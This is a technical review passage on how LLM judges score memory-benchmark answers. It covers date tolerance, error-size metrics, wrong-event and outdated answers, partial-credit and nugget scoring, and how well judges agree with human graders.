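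The prompt mentions a "window of date", but it is unclear whether this covers durations, such as a number of days. Hu and colleagues treat "6 days" as wrong when the gold answer is 7. Time zones would be a weak reason to accept "6 days", because a conversion that shifts both the start and the end by a day leaves the duration unchanged.

The three sets of instructions, read literally, give different results for the same replies:

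| Gold answer | Reply | LongMemEval, temporal questions | EverMemBench | Generous LoCoMo prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | May 7th | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 7 May | 8 May | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 18 days | 19 days | Accept | Unclear | Unclear |
| 1 month | 2 months | Accept | Reject | Unclear |
| 20 December | December | Reject | Reject | Unclear |

The generous prompt is unclear on durations because its clause about time covers only dates, months and years. A judge may then apply the general rule about matching topics, which almost any number of days would pass. The table is also based on the assumption that the clause about time overrides the general rule when a date is wrong. A judge that gives the general rule more weight could accept "8 May" too.

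Hu and colleagues compared their judge with people. For each of two memory systems, five human graders marked answers to 30 open-ended questions, and the judge's accuracy was 96.7%, or 29 out of 30. Questions about durations make up 300 of the test's 762 open-ended questions, so a random sample of 30 would contain about 12, too few to show whether the judge handles the one-day window as intended.

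### How common are errors of exactly one?

An off-by-one tolerance matters more if systems often miss by one, and there is evidence that they do. In *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, published in the Findings of the EMNLP conference, Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) collected 3,434 questions whose answers are all dates or durations. About half come from TempTabQA, which asks about tables from Wikipedia, and the rest from Test of Time, a set of synthetic questions. They tested six open models on these questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

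The most common error in both sets was being off by exactly one unit, which made up 49% of the errors on TempTabQA and 12% on Test of Time. Being off by two units came next, at 7% and 5%.

Abbood and colleagues attribute many of these errors to questions that have two defensible answers. For example, if a table gives only a person's year of birth, their age in a later year could be either of two numbers. Counting conventions also cause some errors. Test of Time includes "trick" questions, where models get confused about whether to include the first and last dates. These questions make up 7% of that set but 22% of the wrong answers that are off by exactly one.

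If a system gets 60% of duration questions exactly right and half of its errors are off by one, as on TempTabQA, a judge with LongMemEval's clause would give it about 80%. With Test of Time's share of off-by-one errors, the score would be about 65%. The models in those tests answered from tables and short texts, not months of dialogue, so the share for memory systems could be quite different. Some of the extra marks would be deserved because the question was ambiguous.

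### Measuring the size of an error

Abbood and colleagues recommend measuring how far an answer is from the correct one, in addition to checking for an exact match. In one of their examples, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0.057 when asked how many days the Ingenuity helicopter took to reach Mars. The expected answer was 418. Exact match gives 0.057 the same score as 417, which is off by only one day.

They use two measures from forecasting. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the sum of the predicted and correct values:

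sMAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|)

Here y is the correct answer, ŷ is the system's answer and n is the number of questions. The result ranges from 0%, a perfect score, to 100%. An answer that the program can't read as a number also scores 100%.

If the correct answer is 18 days and the reply is 19, sMAPE is 1/37, or 2.7%. If the correct answer is one month and the reply is two, it is 1/3, or 33%. The second error is therefore about 12 times as large by this measure, while the off-by-one clause accepts both. sMAPE also penalises answers that are too low more than answers that are too high by the same amount. If the correct answer is 2 months, a reply of 1 scores 33% and a reply of 3 scores 20%.

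The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares the errors with how much the correct answers themselves vary. As the paper describes it in words,

MASE = average of |ŷ − y| / average of |y − ȳ|

where ȳ is the mean of the correct answers in the same unit. (The printed formula instead divides each error by that answer's own distance from the mean, which would be impossible for an answer that equals the mean.) A value above 1 means that the system's typical error is larger than the typical spread of the answers.

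For example, four of the LongMemEval answers on Vectorize's pages are day counts of 7, 14, 18 and 19. Their mean is 14.5 and their average distance from it is 4 days, so a one-day error has a scaled value of 0.25. Three of the test's month counts are 2, 5 and 6, with an average distance of about 1.56 months from their mean, so a one-month error has a scaled value of 0.64. Under MASE, a one-month error is also larger than a one-day error, but by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 12. Unlike sMAPE, MASE gives a one-month error the same weight whether the correct answer is one month or six.

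The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Llama-3.3-70B leads on exact match, but Qwen2.5-14B overtakes it on sMAPE. On MASE, Llama-3.3-70B leads again and Llama-3.1-8B moves from last place to second.

Neither measure is ready to replace the judge in a memory test. MASE can handle calendar dates, but sMAPE can't, because a date can't be wrong by a percentage. Both need a program to extract a number or date from the reply, which is difficult when the reply is "the week after her birthday". Abbood and colleagues left out 115 answers that were hard to score, including date ranges and answers with several parts. They also say the benefits still need checking, for example against human preferences.

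### Errors that remain when the judge can see the source

Missing context and vague rules don't explain every failure. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that had both the source text and detailed date rules, though on clinical notes rather than dialogue. A language model read 52 hospital discharge summaries, listed 15,891 events and gave each a date or a time label. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the results. Human annotators, guided by clinicians, also reviewed every event.

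The rules penalise dates that are less or more precise than the note supports. "May" is an error if the note supports 9 May, and so is "9 May" if the note supports only May. Events from before the hospital stay that the note doesn't date should get the label "pre-admission" and no date.

The humans found 608 errors about time and the judge found 602, but they often flagged different events, and kappa was only 0.62. The humans found 175 cases where the model gave a specific time to something that should have had only the pre-admission label. Most of these were medications that the patient was already taking, and the rest were facts such as age and sex. The judge missed 169 of the 175, or 96.6%.

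The judge also reported 200 errors that the humans did not. Of these, 80 concerned the limits of a date range and 56 concerned dates that the judge marked as too coarse. Zhang and colleagues think much of this reflects unclear boundaries between the error categories. The totals looked so similar because the judge missed nearly as many errors as it added.

Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro again, with separate instructions, to judge prose summaries of the corrected timelines. This time it was far too strict. It reported 262 errors, 257 of them about time, but the human reviewers upheld only 39 of the 262. One summary accounted for 100 of the reported errors, and the reviewers upheld five of those. The reviewers checked only the reported errors, so it is unknown how many the judge missed.

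## Can a judge tell when an answer describes the wrong event?

An event-instance error is an answer about the wrong occurrence of a repeated event, or about a different but similar event. A judge can usually reject such an answer if the gold answer names the correct event or gives a detail unique to it. The judge is less reliable if the reply leaves out the detail that would reveal the mix-up, or if the question fits two real events equally well.

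These errors take four forms:

| Error | Question | What the system replies with |
|---|---|---|
| Another occurrence of a repeated event | How long is it since the user's last museum visit with a friend? | The time since a visit with the user's father |
| A similar event near the same date | What business milestone did the user mention four weeks ago? | An influencer's promotion instead of a first client contract |
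| An outdated value | Where does the user work? | The user's previous employer |
| The right event, credited to the wrong person | What does Alice think of the plan? | Alice's opinion, credited to Bob |

### When two answers are defensible

Some questions don't specify which event they mean. Zep's blog post *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* gives the example of a LoCoMo question that asks when someone went camping, though that person camped in both July and August. Zep has a commercial reason to criticise the test, since the post disputes results that ranked its memory product below that of its competitor Mem0, but the ambiguity is a problem for any system.

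If the gold answer is "July" and a system replies "August", the judge should reject the answer even under the generous prompt, because August is a different period. But a person who checked the conversation would find the August trip and could reasonably accept the answer.

Now suppose there was only one trip, in July, and the system made up the August date. The judge receives the same question, gold answer and reply as before, so it has no basis for giving a different mark, even though rejecting the reply is now clearly right. Better instructions can't solve this, because only the conversation shows whether there was a second trip.

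The best reply to the camping question would give both months. A judge following LongMemEval's general instructions would accept it because it contains the gold answer. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) includes a stricter LoCoMo prompt, which requires the judge to reject replies with unsupported information. A judge given only "July" as the gold answer may well decide that the August trip is unsupported and mark the reply wrong.

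### The milestone from four weeks ago

The milestone question comes from LongMemEval, and Vectorize publishes the full record of how its system answered it. The gold answer is that the user signed a contract with their first client. The question's date is 28 March 2023, so the system counted back 28 days and looked for business news from 28 February. It found that an influencer had promoted the user's handmade jewellery to 10,000 followers, and that the user had mentioned a Facebook advert and an Instagram poll. It chose the promotion, partly because the user had described it as a great success.

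The system's date arithmetic was correct, but none of the 75 memories it retrieved mentioned the contract. The judge rejected the answer for describing an influencer collaboration instead of the contract. It could do this without checking whether the promotion had really happened, because the gold answer named a different event.

The judge would have had a harder task if the question had asked for the date of the milestone, because a reply containing only a date doesn't show which event it refers to. If two events fell on the same day, the system could pick the wrong one and still match the gold answer.

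### Why the wrong event can look right

Under generous grading, even the influencer answer might pass. It is about a success in the user's business, so a judge could decide that it "touches on the same topic" as the gold answer. *MGMem* still used this wording in November 2026. The risk is greater with repeated events. Two camping trips may well involve the same people, place and activities, so a reply about the wrong trip can share most of its words with the gold answer.

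The closest thing to a direct test comes from penfieldlabs, who wrote deliberately wrong answers to LoCoMo's 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade them. The judge rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of wrong answers that were vague but on the right topic. An answer about the wrong event usually contains specific details, so the 89% figure is probably the better guide, and the judge would still accept about one in nine such answers. However, penfieldlabs did not report separately on wrong details that were true of another event in the same conversation, which might be more or less convincing than invented ones.

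*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the generous instruction about topics but adds a rule telling the judge to reject correct information if the reply credits it to the wrong person. If the question asks for Alice's opinion and the reply says Bob holds it, the reply is wrong even when the opinion matches the gold answer. This rule should catch the last error in the table, provided the reply names Bob. It will also penalise correct replies to questions where LoCoMo's answer key credits the wrong speaker.

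Shen and colleagues also try to prevent these errors before grading. They tell the answering model to reply "Not answerable" if the question is about Caroline's charity race and the memories mention only Melanie's. Their judge prompt has no similar rule for two events in the same person's life. The prompt in *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* comes closer because it tells the judge to reject a reply that misses a key event, time or place. This rule can help only if the question or gold answer includes those details.

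### Outdated values

Outdated values are easier to study because the test writers know both the old value and the new one. *PreCoMem* (2026) reports that every knowledge-update question in LongMemEval has an old value that a newer one replaced. If a system gives only the old value, its reply conflicts with the gold answer, so the judge should reject it.

Replies that contain both the old and new values are harder to grade. Suppose the user left a job at a bank to work at a school. "You used to work at a bank and now work at a school" is correct, while "You work at a bank, though you once mentioned a school" is wrong, but both contain the gold answer. LongMemEval's rule for updates allows a reply to include both values, so the judge has to work out which job the reply presents as current. Such replies caused some of the judge's errors in *EvalMem*.

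The judge in *PACMI* (2026) receives a list of the outdated memories and marks separately whether the answer is correct, whether it uses an outdated memory as if it were current, and whether it resists a false premise in the question. Mentioning an old value as a contrast, or using it to answer a question about the past, does not count as treating it as current.

Human checks suggest that judges handle outdated information fairly well when a test focuses on it. In *STALE* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that a memory is no longer valid, the judge agreed with human labels on 95.8% of 240 responses, with a kappa of 0.92. Agreement fell to 91% on the hardest of its three question types. *STALE* calls its automatic scores slightly conservative, meaning the judge tended to be too strict.

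*BlindToChange* (2026) found even fewer judging errors in a test of whether agents with web search take account of changes such as a person's death. One of the researchers labelled 800 responses without seeing the judge's marks and disagreed with two of its 400 acceptances and four of its 400 rejections. The answers did not come from dialogue memory, so the result may not carry over to long conversations.

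### A human check of why answers failed

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM judge to say why an answer had failed, which is harder than marking it right or wrong. They were looking for "state drift", where the model has the relevant fact available but acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. The other categories included failed retrieval, faulty reasoning and a correct answer in the wrong format.

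Two people checked the judge on 12 failures from LongMemEval and MemoryArena, which tests agents on tasks such as shopping and search. The sample was deliberately hard, since judges had disputed six of the 12. The annotators answered fixed questions about each failure, such as whether the correct fact was available to the model, and their answers determined its category.

Two annotators assessed whether each of the 12 failures was drift. One agreed with the judge in seven cases (58.3%) and the other in five (41.7%). The annotators agreed with each other in ten cases (83.3%, kappa 0.43), but chose the same detailed category in only six.

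The judge labelled half the cases as drift, so an annotator would agree with it half the time by chance. The reported percentages give a kappa of about 0.17 for one annotator and −0.17 for the other, both close to the 0 expected by chance. The annotators labelled one and three cases as drift, compared with the judge's six.

These figures don't show how often the judge errs on ordinary cases, and they say little about how well it would mark answers right or wrong. The reasons for the disputes are more informative. In five cases, both annotators chose the same alternative to the judge's label, mostly for one of two reasons:

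- The system named a person when the gold answer was a date or year. The judge called this drift, but the annotators put it down to the form of the answer.
- The system gave a form of the answer that the answer key's own notes allowed, such as an alternative name. The judge called this a format error, but the annotators saw no failure at all.

In the first group, the judge treated an answer of the wrong kind as an outdated fact. The second group affects scores more because the judge counted acceptable answers as failures.

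In a separate exercise, the annotators described six other failures in their own words before seeing the categories. Every description fitted an existing category, which suggests that the categories are sensible and that the difficulty is in telling them apart.

To avoid over-counting on LongMemEval, Fan and colleagues label a failure as drift only if judges from two model families agree. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 questions wrong with all the relevant sessions in its prompt, and 16 of those failures were drift by this standard. The human annotators used the label less often than the judge did, so the true number may be lower. Only two of the eight failures on knowledge-update questions were drift, so outdated values were not the usual cause even there.

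### The $720 workshop total

A system can also find all the right events but count different ones than the answer key does. One LongMemEval question asks how much the user spent on workshops over four months. The gold answer is $720, which includes a $500 workshop. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) examined that workshop as part of a wider audit.

The question is dated 26 February 2023. In a chat that day, the user says, "I paid $500 to attend", as if the workshop were over. But according to the history, the workshop's dates are 15 and 16 March, more than two weeks later.

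Given the same retrieved sessions, Grok-4.6 left out the workshop and answered $220, while Claude Opus included it and answered $720. Each model gave the same answer in both of its runs, and the judge marked $220 wrong and $720 right every time.

Either total is defensible, and the judge simply followed the gold answer. The workshop falls outside the four months if counted by its date, but the user had already paid the $500, and the question is about spending.

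The case is difficult even for someone who can read the whole history. Chanhnourack first classified the gold answer as a clear defect, believing that the $500 fee appeared nowhere in the evidence. The user's remark was found in a later check of the retrieved sessions, and Chanhnourack reclassified the question as a boundary case. No independent reviewer has checked that decision.

The audit found a few similar disputes. Grok-4.6 failed 25 of the 470 answerable questions in at least one run, and Chanhnourack attributes about four of these failures to the model choosing a competing answer that the history also supported. The disputes include whether planning to move changes where someone lives, and whether being offered a property counts as viewing it.

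### How common are these errors?

There is very little direct evidence on how often judges accept answers about the wrong event. Neither Shu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues counted such answers separately, though some may be among the time errors both reported.

Researchers have measured event mix-ups more directly in video. *EgoProbe* (2026) asks multiple-choice questions about long first-person videos, and some of the wrong options are true of another event in the footage. One model, StreamForest, answered 43% of questions correctly when there was one related event and 31% when there were three or more. All the models chose options from other events more often than they would have by guessing at random.

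*Event-STVG* (2026) tests whether models can find a particular event in a video, and its soccer footage often contains several events of the same type. On 209 such queries, lengthening the video from one minute to ten raised models' rate of picking the wrong occurrence by 13 to 20 percentage points.

Both studies suggest that mix-ups become more common as similar events accumulate, which could also happen over months of conversation. But they measure the models' mistakes by comparing answers with labelled options or events, without an LLM judge. How often a judge would accept the same mistakes in a free-text reply is still unknown.

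## How should a partly correct answer be scored?

The best scoring rule depends on what the score is for. An answer that gives three of four required items can earn 0, 0.5, 0.75 or full marks under rules researchers use today. The choice of rule can also affect which of two systems scores higher.

### Four kinds of partly correct answer

Suppose a question asks which activities Anna took up this year, and the gold answer is pottery, swimming, hiking and chess. A reply can fall short of a clean, complete answer in several ways:

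| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete list | "Pottery, swimming and hiking" |
| Vague answer on the right topic | "She tried some new hobbies" |
| Correct answer with a wrong addition | "Pottery, swimming, hiking, chess and tennis" |
| Hedged answer | "Probably pottery, swimming, hiking and chess, but I'm not sure" |

Even strict instructions differ on whether a wrong addition makes an answer incorrect. *AgentGym2* (2026), which tests AI agents on realistic tasks, gives its judge an example in which the gold answer is "Malia and Sasha" and both "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" are incorrect. LongMemEval's general instructions only require the response to contain the correct answer, so a judge that reads them literally would accept the reply that adds tennis.

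Hedging can mean two things. A system may express doubt about a single answer, which *AgentGym2* allows if the reply includes the whole gold answer and nothing wrong. Or it may offer several answers instead of committing to one. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a web research test with 900 questions, would fail the answer "Canberra or Sydney" for the capital of Australia, for example, because the user still has to choose.

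Vagueness is harder to define because an answer can leave out a detail that the question doesn't require. The LoCoMo judge in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) should accept "harmless omissions" but reject replies that are too vague to match the reference answer. But the judge gets only the reference answer and the reply, not the question. If the reference is "a bicycle from her father" and the reply is "a bicycle", the omission is harmless if the question was what she got, but not if it was who gave it to her.

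### One answer under each rule

Now suppose the system replies "pottery, swimming, hiking and tennis", which is three correct activities and one wrong one.

The reply scores 0 under strict grading because it leaves out chess. It scores 1 under a literal reading of generous grading because it is on the right topic. A three-level scheme would label it "partial", which usually earns half a mark.

Nugget scoring splits the gold answer into pieces of information, called nuggets, and checks the reply for each one. Here each activity in the gold answer is a nugget, and the reply contains three of the four, so it scores 0.75. Mentioning tennis doesn't lower the score because the judge only looks for the nuggets.

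Item precision and recall take both omissions and additions into account. If S is the set of items in the reply and G is the set in the gold answer, Gupta and colleagues define

P = |S ∩ G| / |S|

R = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Precision P is the share of the reply's items that are correct, and recall R is the share of the gold items that the reply includes. Item F1 combines the two as token F1 does, but counts whole items instead of words. The reply has three correct items out of four, and the gold answer also has four, so all three measures equal 0.75.

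Other replies to the same question separate the rules more clearly:

| Reply | Strict | Generous | Three-level | Nuggets | Precision | Recall | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 right, 1 wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
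| 4 right, 6 wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The strict column follows LongMemEval's wording. The last two replies would score 0 under the rule in *AgentGym2*. The three-level column assumes that the judge marks a reply "partial" whenever it omits something or adds something wrong.

The three-level scheme gives all five replies the same mark, although some are much more useful than others. Nugget scoring gives the incomplete lists different scores, but it also gives full marks to a reply with six invented activities. Precision ignores omissions, so a system that names only pottery gets a perfect score. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, includes a similar reply that has perfect precision but leaves out two of four required elements.

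F1 avoids both extremes, but it doesn't show why a reply scored low. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sort replies into four groups: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct with extraneous answers. Replies in the last group contain the whole gold answer plus something wrong.

### How the rule can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical comparison, System A is fully right on 60% of questions and wrong on the rest. System B is fully right on 50%, partly right on 40% and wrong on 10%.

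| | Strict grading | Half credit | Generous grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System B | 50 | 70 | 90 |

System A leads by 10 points under strict grading, which gives partial answers no credit, and system B leads by 30 under generous grading, which gives them full credit. If a partial answer earns a fraction c of a full mark, B scores 50 + 40c, while A scores 60 whatever the value of c. They tie at c = 0.25, so B wins whenever a partial answer is worth more than a quarter of a complete one.

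The same calculation applies to a judge that gives only full marks or none. If it is supposed to grade strictly but gives full marks to more than one in four partly correct answers, B will score higher, even if the judge marks everything else correctly.

Under strict grading, longer gold answers are also harder to get completely right. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of recalling each item, independently of the others. It will get a two-item list completely right 64% of the time, but a four-item list only 41% of the time. A low strict score on list questions may therefore reflect the length of the lists more than a particular weakness in the system's memory.

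*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) measured a similar effect outside dialogue, on answers that form chains of one to three links. When a chain had to be completely right to count, the average recall of three models was 34.4 points lower on three-link chains than on single links. When each correct link earned credit, the drop was 13.6 points, so most of the apparent decline came from requiring the whole chain to be right.

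Precision can also change a ranking. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants on 50 real group chats from a Chinese app. For recall questions, its judge counts the required facts a reply recovers (H) and any additional factual points (E). Precision is H / (H + E).

Some questions involve conflicting information, such as a departure date that the group later changed. On these, the memory system EverMemOS recovered 56% of the required facts, compared with 38% for GPT-5.6-terra, which read the whole chat. But EverMemOS had the lower F1, 0.30 against 0.36, which suggests that it added many other facts. F1 doesn't distinguish between true and false additions, so it can penalise a system for correct information that nobody requested. Which system did better depends on how much the extra information bothers the user.

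### Deliberately vague answers

Vague answers are the most serious problem for generous grading. In the penfieldlabs test, the judge graded deliberately wrong answers to LoCoMo's 1,540 questions. It accepted 62.81% of the vague answers, compared with about 11% of those with specific errors.

Unlike a wrong name, a vague answer such as "she tried some new hobbies" doesn't contradict the gold answer. A judge that looks for contradictions won't catch it, and one that follows the generous instruction literally should accept it.

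The 62.81% acceptance rate is a worst case because the answers were designed to be vague and wrong. Its effect on a real score depends on how many such answers a system gives. If the judge accepts all correct answers, a system that is right 70% of the time would score about 89% if all its wrong answers were vague, and about 73% if they all contained specific errors.

Ordinary systems are probably closer to the lower figure. Shu and colleagues checked real LoCoMo answers and found that the judge accepted 17% of the wrong ones. At the acceptance rates penfieldlabs found, that would mean about one in eight wrong answers was vague. This estimate is rough because the two tests probably used different judge models.

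penfieldlabs argue that when a judge accepts 63% of wrong answers, score differences below that threshold can't be interpreted. This doesn't follow. The 63% is the acceptance rate for one kind of wrong answer, and it isn't a margin of error on a system's total score. If two systems give vague answers equally often, the judge raises both scores by the same amount and the gap between them stays about the same.

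The test does reveal a loophole, because a system that found the right conversation every time but never extracted any details could score about 63%. For comparison, the *Mem0* paper reported 66.9% for one version of a working memory system. Developers who tune their systems to raise this judge's score could unintentionally make the answers vaguer.

### Three and four labels

With a label for partial answers, the judge doesn't have to accept or reject them outright. *Locomo-Plus* uses "correct", "partial" and "wrong" for questions about facts and common sense. If the gold answer is "grilled salmon" and the system replies "seafood", the label is "partial" because the reply has the right general idea but isn't specific enough.

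Answers to questions about time can get only two labels, and the judge's instructions rule out partial credit. The same is true for unanswerable questions, which the system either refuses to answer or doesn't, and for the new "cognitive" questions, which test whether a reply takes account of something like a user's earlier goal.

The published scores of the 11 models that read the whole conversation imply that a partial answer earns half a mark. For example, one model scored 39.54% on the 282 multi-hop questions, which is 111.5 marks. The models' scores on time questions all correspond to whole numbers of marks, as expected when the judge has only two labels to choose from.

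The judge's agreement with two human graders was 0.80 and 0.82, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. According to penfieldlabs, this check covered only the new cognitive questions, but it may have covered more, because one disagreement that *Locomo-Plus* describes is about an original LoCoMo question on the date of a charity race. Even so, time questions and cognitive questions both have only two labels, so neither can show whether the judge uses "partial" as people would.

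In *A-TMA*, Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) checked a three-level judge, Llama 3.3 70B, against a human annotator. The annotator labelled 100 answers without seeing the judge's labels or the names of the systems. Half the answers came from LoCoMo and half from the paper's own test, LTP, which asks about facts that change.

The judge and the annotator chose the same label for 80 of the 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.70. Combining "correct" and "partially correct" into one acceptable category raised agreement to 93 answers and kappa to 0.85. So 13 of the 20 disagreements were about whether an acceptable answer was fully or partly correct. Many involved relative time expressions in LoCoMo or answers that named the right thing but left out a required qualifier. Agreement on the three labels was 88% for LTP and 72% for LoCoMo.

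This matters for strict grading, which has to separate fully correct answers from all others. The judge and the annotator would have agreed on that distinction for between 80 and 87 of the 100 answers. Confusing "correct" with "partially correct" changes an answer's score by a full mark under strict grading, by half a mark under half credit, and not at all if both count as acceptable.

In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) label LongMemEval answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or insufficient (vague, evasive or impossible to verify), but only "correct" answers count towards the score. They argue that a judge with just two labels tends to accept vague or incomplete answers because they overlap with the gold answer, and that the extra labels make this less common.

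That is plausible, but their account of the protocol includes no comparison with human grades. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also receives some mixed instructions. It is supposed to be "reasonably generous" and accept replies that clearly express the same "core fact/topic", which might let a vague answer through. The prompt also lists "insufficient" as an option without including the paper's definition.

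Under the prompt, the judge must also mark a reply incorrect if it mixes correct claims with conflicting wrong ones. A reply that lists three of Anna's activities correctly but adds tennis could therefore be labeled "partially correct" because it omits chess, or "incorrect" if the judge thinks tennis conflicts with the gold answer. The reply scores 0 either way, but the label affects any count of how often the system gets part of an answer right.

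*SleuthBench* (2026), a test of statistical analysis, also labels incomplete lists "partial" but counts only fully correct answers toward accuracy. This keeps the main score strict while still recording near misses.

### Scoring each piece of an answer

Scoring each part of an answer gives a more detailed result than a single label. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in BEAM, a test with 2,000 questions about 100 conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Annotators break the ideal answer to each question into nuggets, the smallest pieces that make sense on their own. An LLM judge then gives the reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for each nugget, and the score is the average.

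If a system said that Anna took up pottery, swimming and "some outdoor activity", the judge might give 1, 1 and 0.5 for the first three nuggets and 0 for chess. The score would be 2.5 / 4, or 0.625.

BEAM treats questions about the order of events differently because a reply can include every event and still get the order wrong. An LLM first matches the events in the reply to those in the gold answer. A program then calculates Kendall's tau-b, which compares the order of every pair of events. With no ties, it is

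τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / total pairs.

Four events form six pairs. If a reply swaps the last two events, five pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Strict grading would give the reply 0. Ren and colleagues found that their judge often gave full marks to nearly correct sequences. A measure like τ would instead give them partial credit based on how many pairs are in the right order.

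The main text of Tavakoli and colleagues' paper reports human ratings only for the conversations, which scored between 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5 for coherence, realism and depth. These ratings don't show how reliably the judge awards half marks.

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes scoring in TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Judges label each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported, and several scores can be calculated from the same labels. The "All" score gives half a mark for partial support, while "All Strict" gives none. The reply with "some outdoor activity" would score 0.625 on the first and 0.5 on the second. "All Strict" is still much more lenient than the strict grading used in memory tests, because it gives credit for each fully supported nugget even when others are missing.

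TREC also separates "vital" nuggets from "okay" ones. Suppose Anna's first three activities were vital and chess was okay. A reply that named only the three vital ones would score 0.75 on All Strict. It would score 1 on the main TREC measure, which ignores okay nuggets, and 3 / 3.5, or 0.86, on a strict weighted measure that counts them at half weight. The choice of which details are vital can change the score as much as the judge does.

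*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared fully automatic nugget scores with scores that involved people. The two ranked whole systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9 when people edited automatically written nuggets and graded the replies, and 0.73 to 0.76 when people wrote the nuggets from scratch and graded the replies. Agreement was weaker on individual questions, where tau was 0.30 to 0.44.

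If there are no ties, two rankings with a tau of 0.9 put 95% of pairs in the same order. With a tau of 0.3, they agree on only 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Automatic nugget scores are therefore much better for comparing systems over many questions than for comparing two individual replies. The TREC replies came from search-based systems, so the figures for memory tests could differ.

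Plain nugget scores don't penalise wrong additions, but a test can add penalties. Hu and colleagues do this for open-ended requests, such as drafting a travel reminder for the group. Each request has its own list of criteria. Good features have weights from 1 to 3 and failures have weights from −1 to −3. The score is

S = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

In one example, a reminder about train tickets earns 3 points for noting that one member wants a window seat and 3 for counting all nine travellers. It loses 2 points if it gives the old departure date. If those were the only criteria, a reply that got the seat and the count right but gave the old date would score 4/6, or 0.67. Without the penalty, it would get full marks even though someone might turn up on the wrong day.

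### Judges that are stricter than people

The deliberately vague answers suggest that judges are too lenient with incomplete information, but several human checks found the opposite.

In *LongRecall*, Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) compared their own judgments with those of three LLMs on whether a statement in a generated answer covered a fact in the reference answer. They used 80 pairs of statements from each of two sets of questions, one that called for lists and one written by experts. The majority votes of the humans and the models agreed closely, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.85. Most disagreements were over matches that the humans accepted and the models rejected.

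One generated answer described the location of the town of Pittston accurately but didn't mention Luzerne County, which was in the reference. People accepted it, but the models rejected it. In another case, the reference had two parts, about communicating conflicts of values and explaining the basis of one's ideals. People considered the answer adequate even though it covered only the first part.

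Ardestani and colleagues say this happened because the models followed the instructions closely while people were more flexible. If so, the models' rejections aren't clearly mistakes, because a grader who is supposed to check for every required detail should probably reject an answer that covers only one of two parts. The models were also sometimes more lenient than people. Some accepted an answer about the Brazilian municipality of Apuí when the reference was about a conservation area called the Apuí Mosaic, and people rejected it.

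Judges can also be too lenient when they check a whole list at once. Ardestani and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to match all the reference facts with all the generated facts in one prompt. On a standard sample of list questions, only 36% of the matches it reported were valid. It sometimes matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer. When their software first selected likely matches and the same model checked each reference fact separately, 78% were valid. Llama 3.3 70B, which had agreed well with the human graders, decided which matches were valid. So a judge that scores single nuggets well may not do as well with a long list of them in one call.

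In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge was also strict when grading answers to legal questions. It agreed with human graders on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, but accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were factually right but not specific enough for the judge.

Hu and colleagues' group-chat study provides evidence closer to memory tests. Three annotators marked every criterion for 180 replies to the open-ended requests. The judge, GPT-5.6-sol, agreed with the human majority on 89.3% of 1,152 decisions, and the annotators agreed with each other on 89.8%. When the judge was wrong, it tended to give too little credit and apply penalties too often. It still ranked the three systems in the same order as every annotator. The check covered only the open-ended requests, so it doesn't validate the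 recall and F1 scores for EverMemOS.

A judge can also seem balanced when compared with one person and too strict when compared with another. In *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), which compares ways of storing long conversations, two people checked a GPT-4o-mini judge on 100 questions. The first accepted two answers that the judge rejected and rejected three that it accepted. The second, working independently, disagreed with the judge on 11 answers and was more lenient on 10 of them.

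The extra credit from the second annotator also went mostly to systems that store the conversation word for word. A more lenient human standard can therefore favour one type of system, just as a more lenient judge can. Before calling a judge too strict or too lenient on partial answers, researchers need to tell the human graders how much of an answer is enough.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

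Strict grading makes sense when someone will act on an answer without checking it. If a user asks an assistant which foods their dinner guests are allergic to, a reply that lists three of four allergies could be dangerous. Giving it half a mark would make the system look more reliable than it is. Here, the most relevant number is the share of answers that are both complete and correct.

Partial credit is more useful than strict grading to a developer who wants to improve a system. A system that recalls three of four items has found most of the relevant conversations and may only need to retrieve a few more messages, while one that recalls none has a bigger problem. Strict grading gives both 0, so an improvement from none to three wouldn't change the score.

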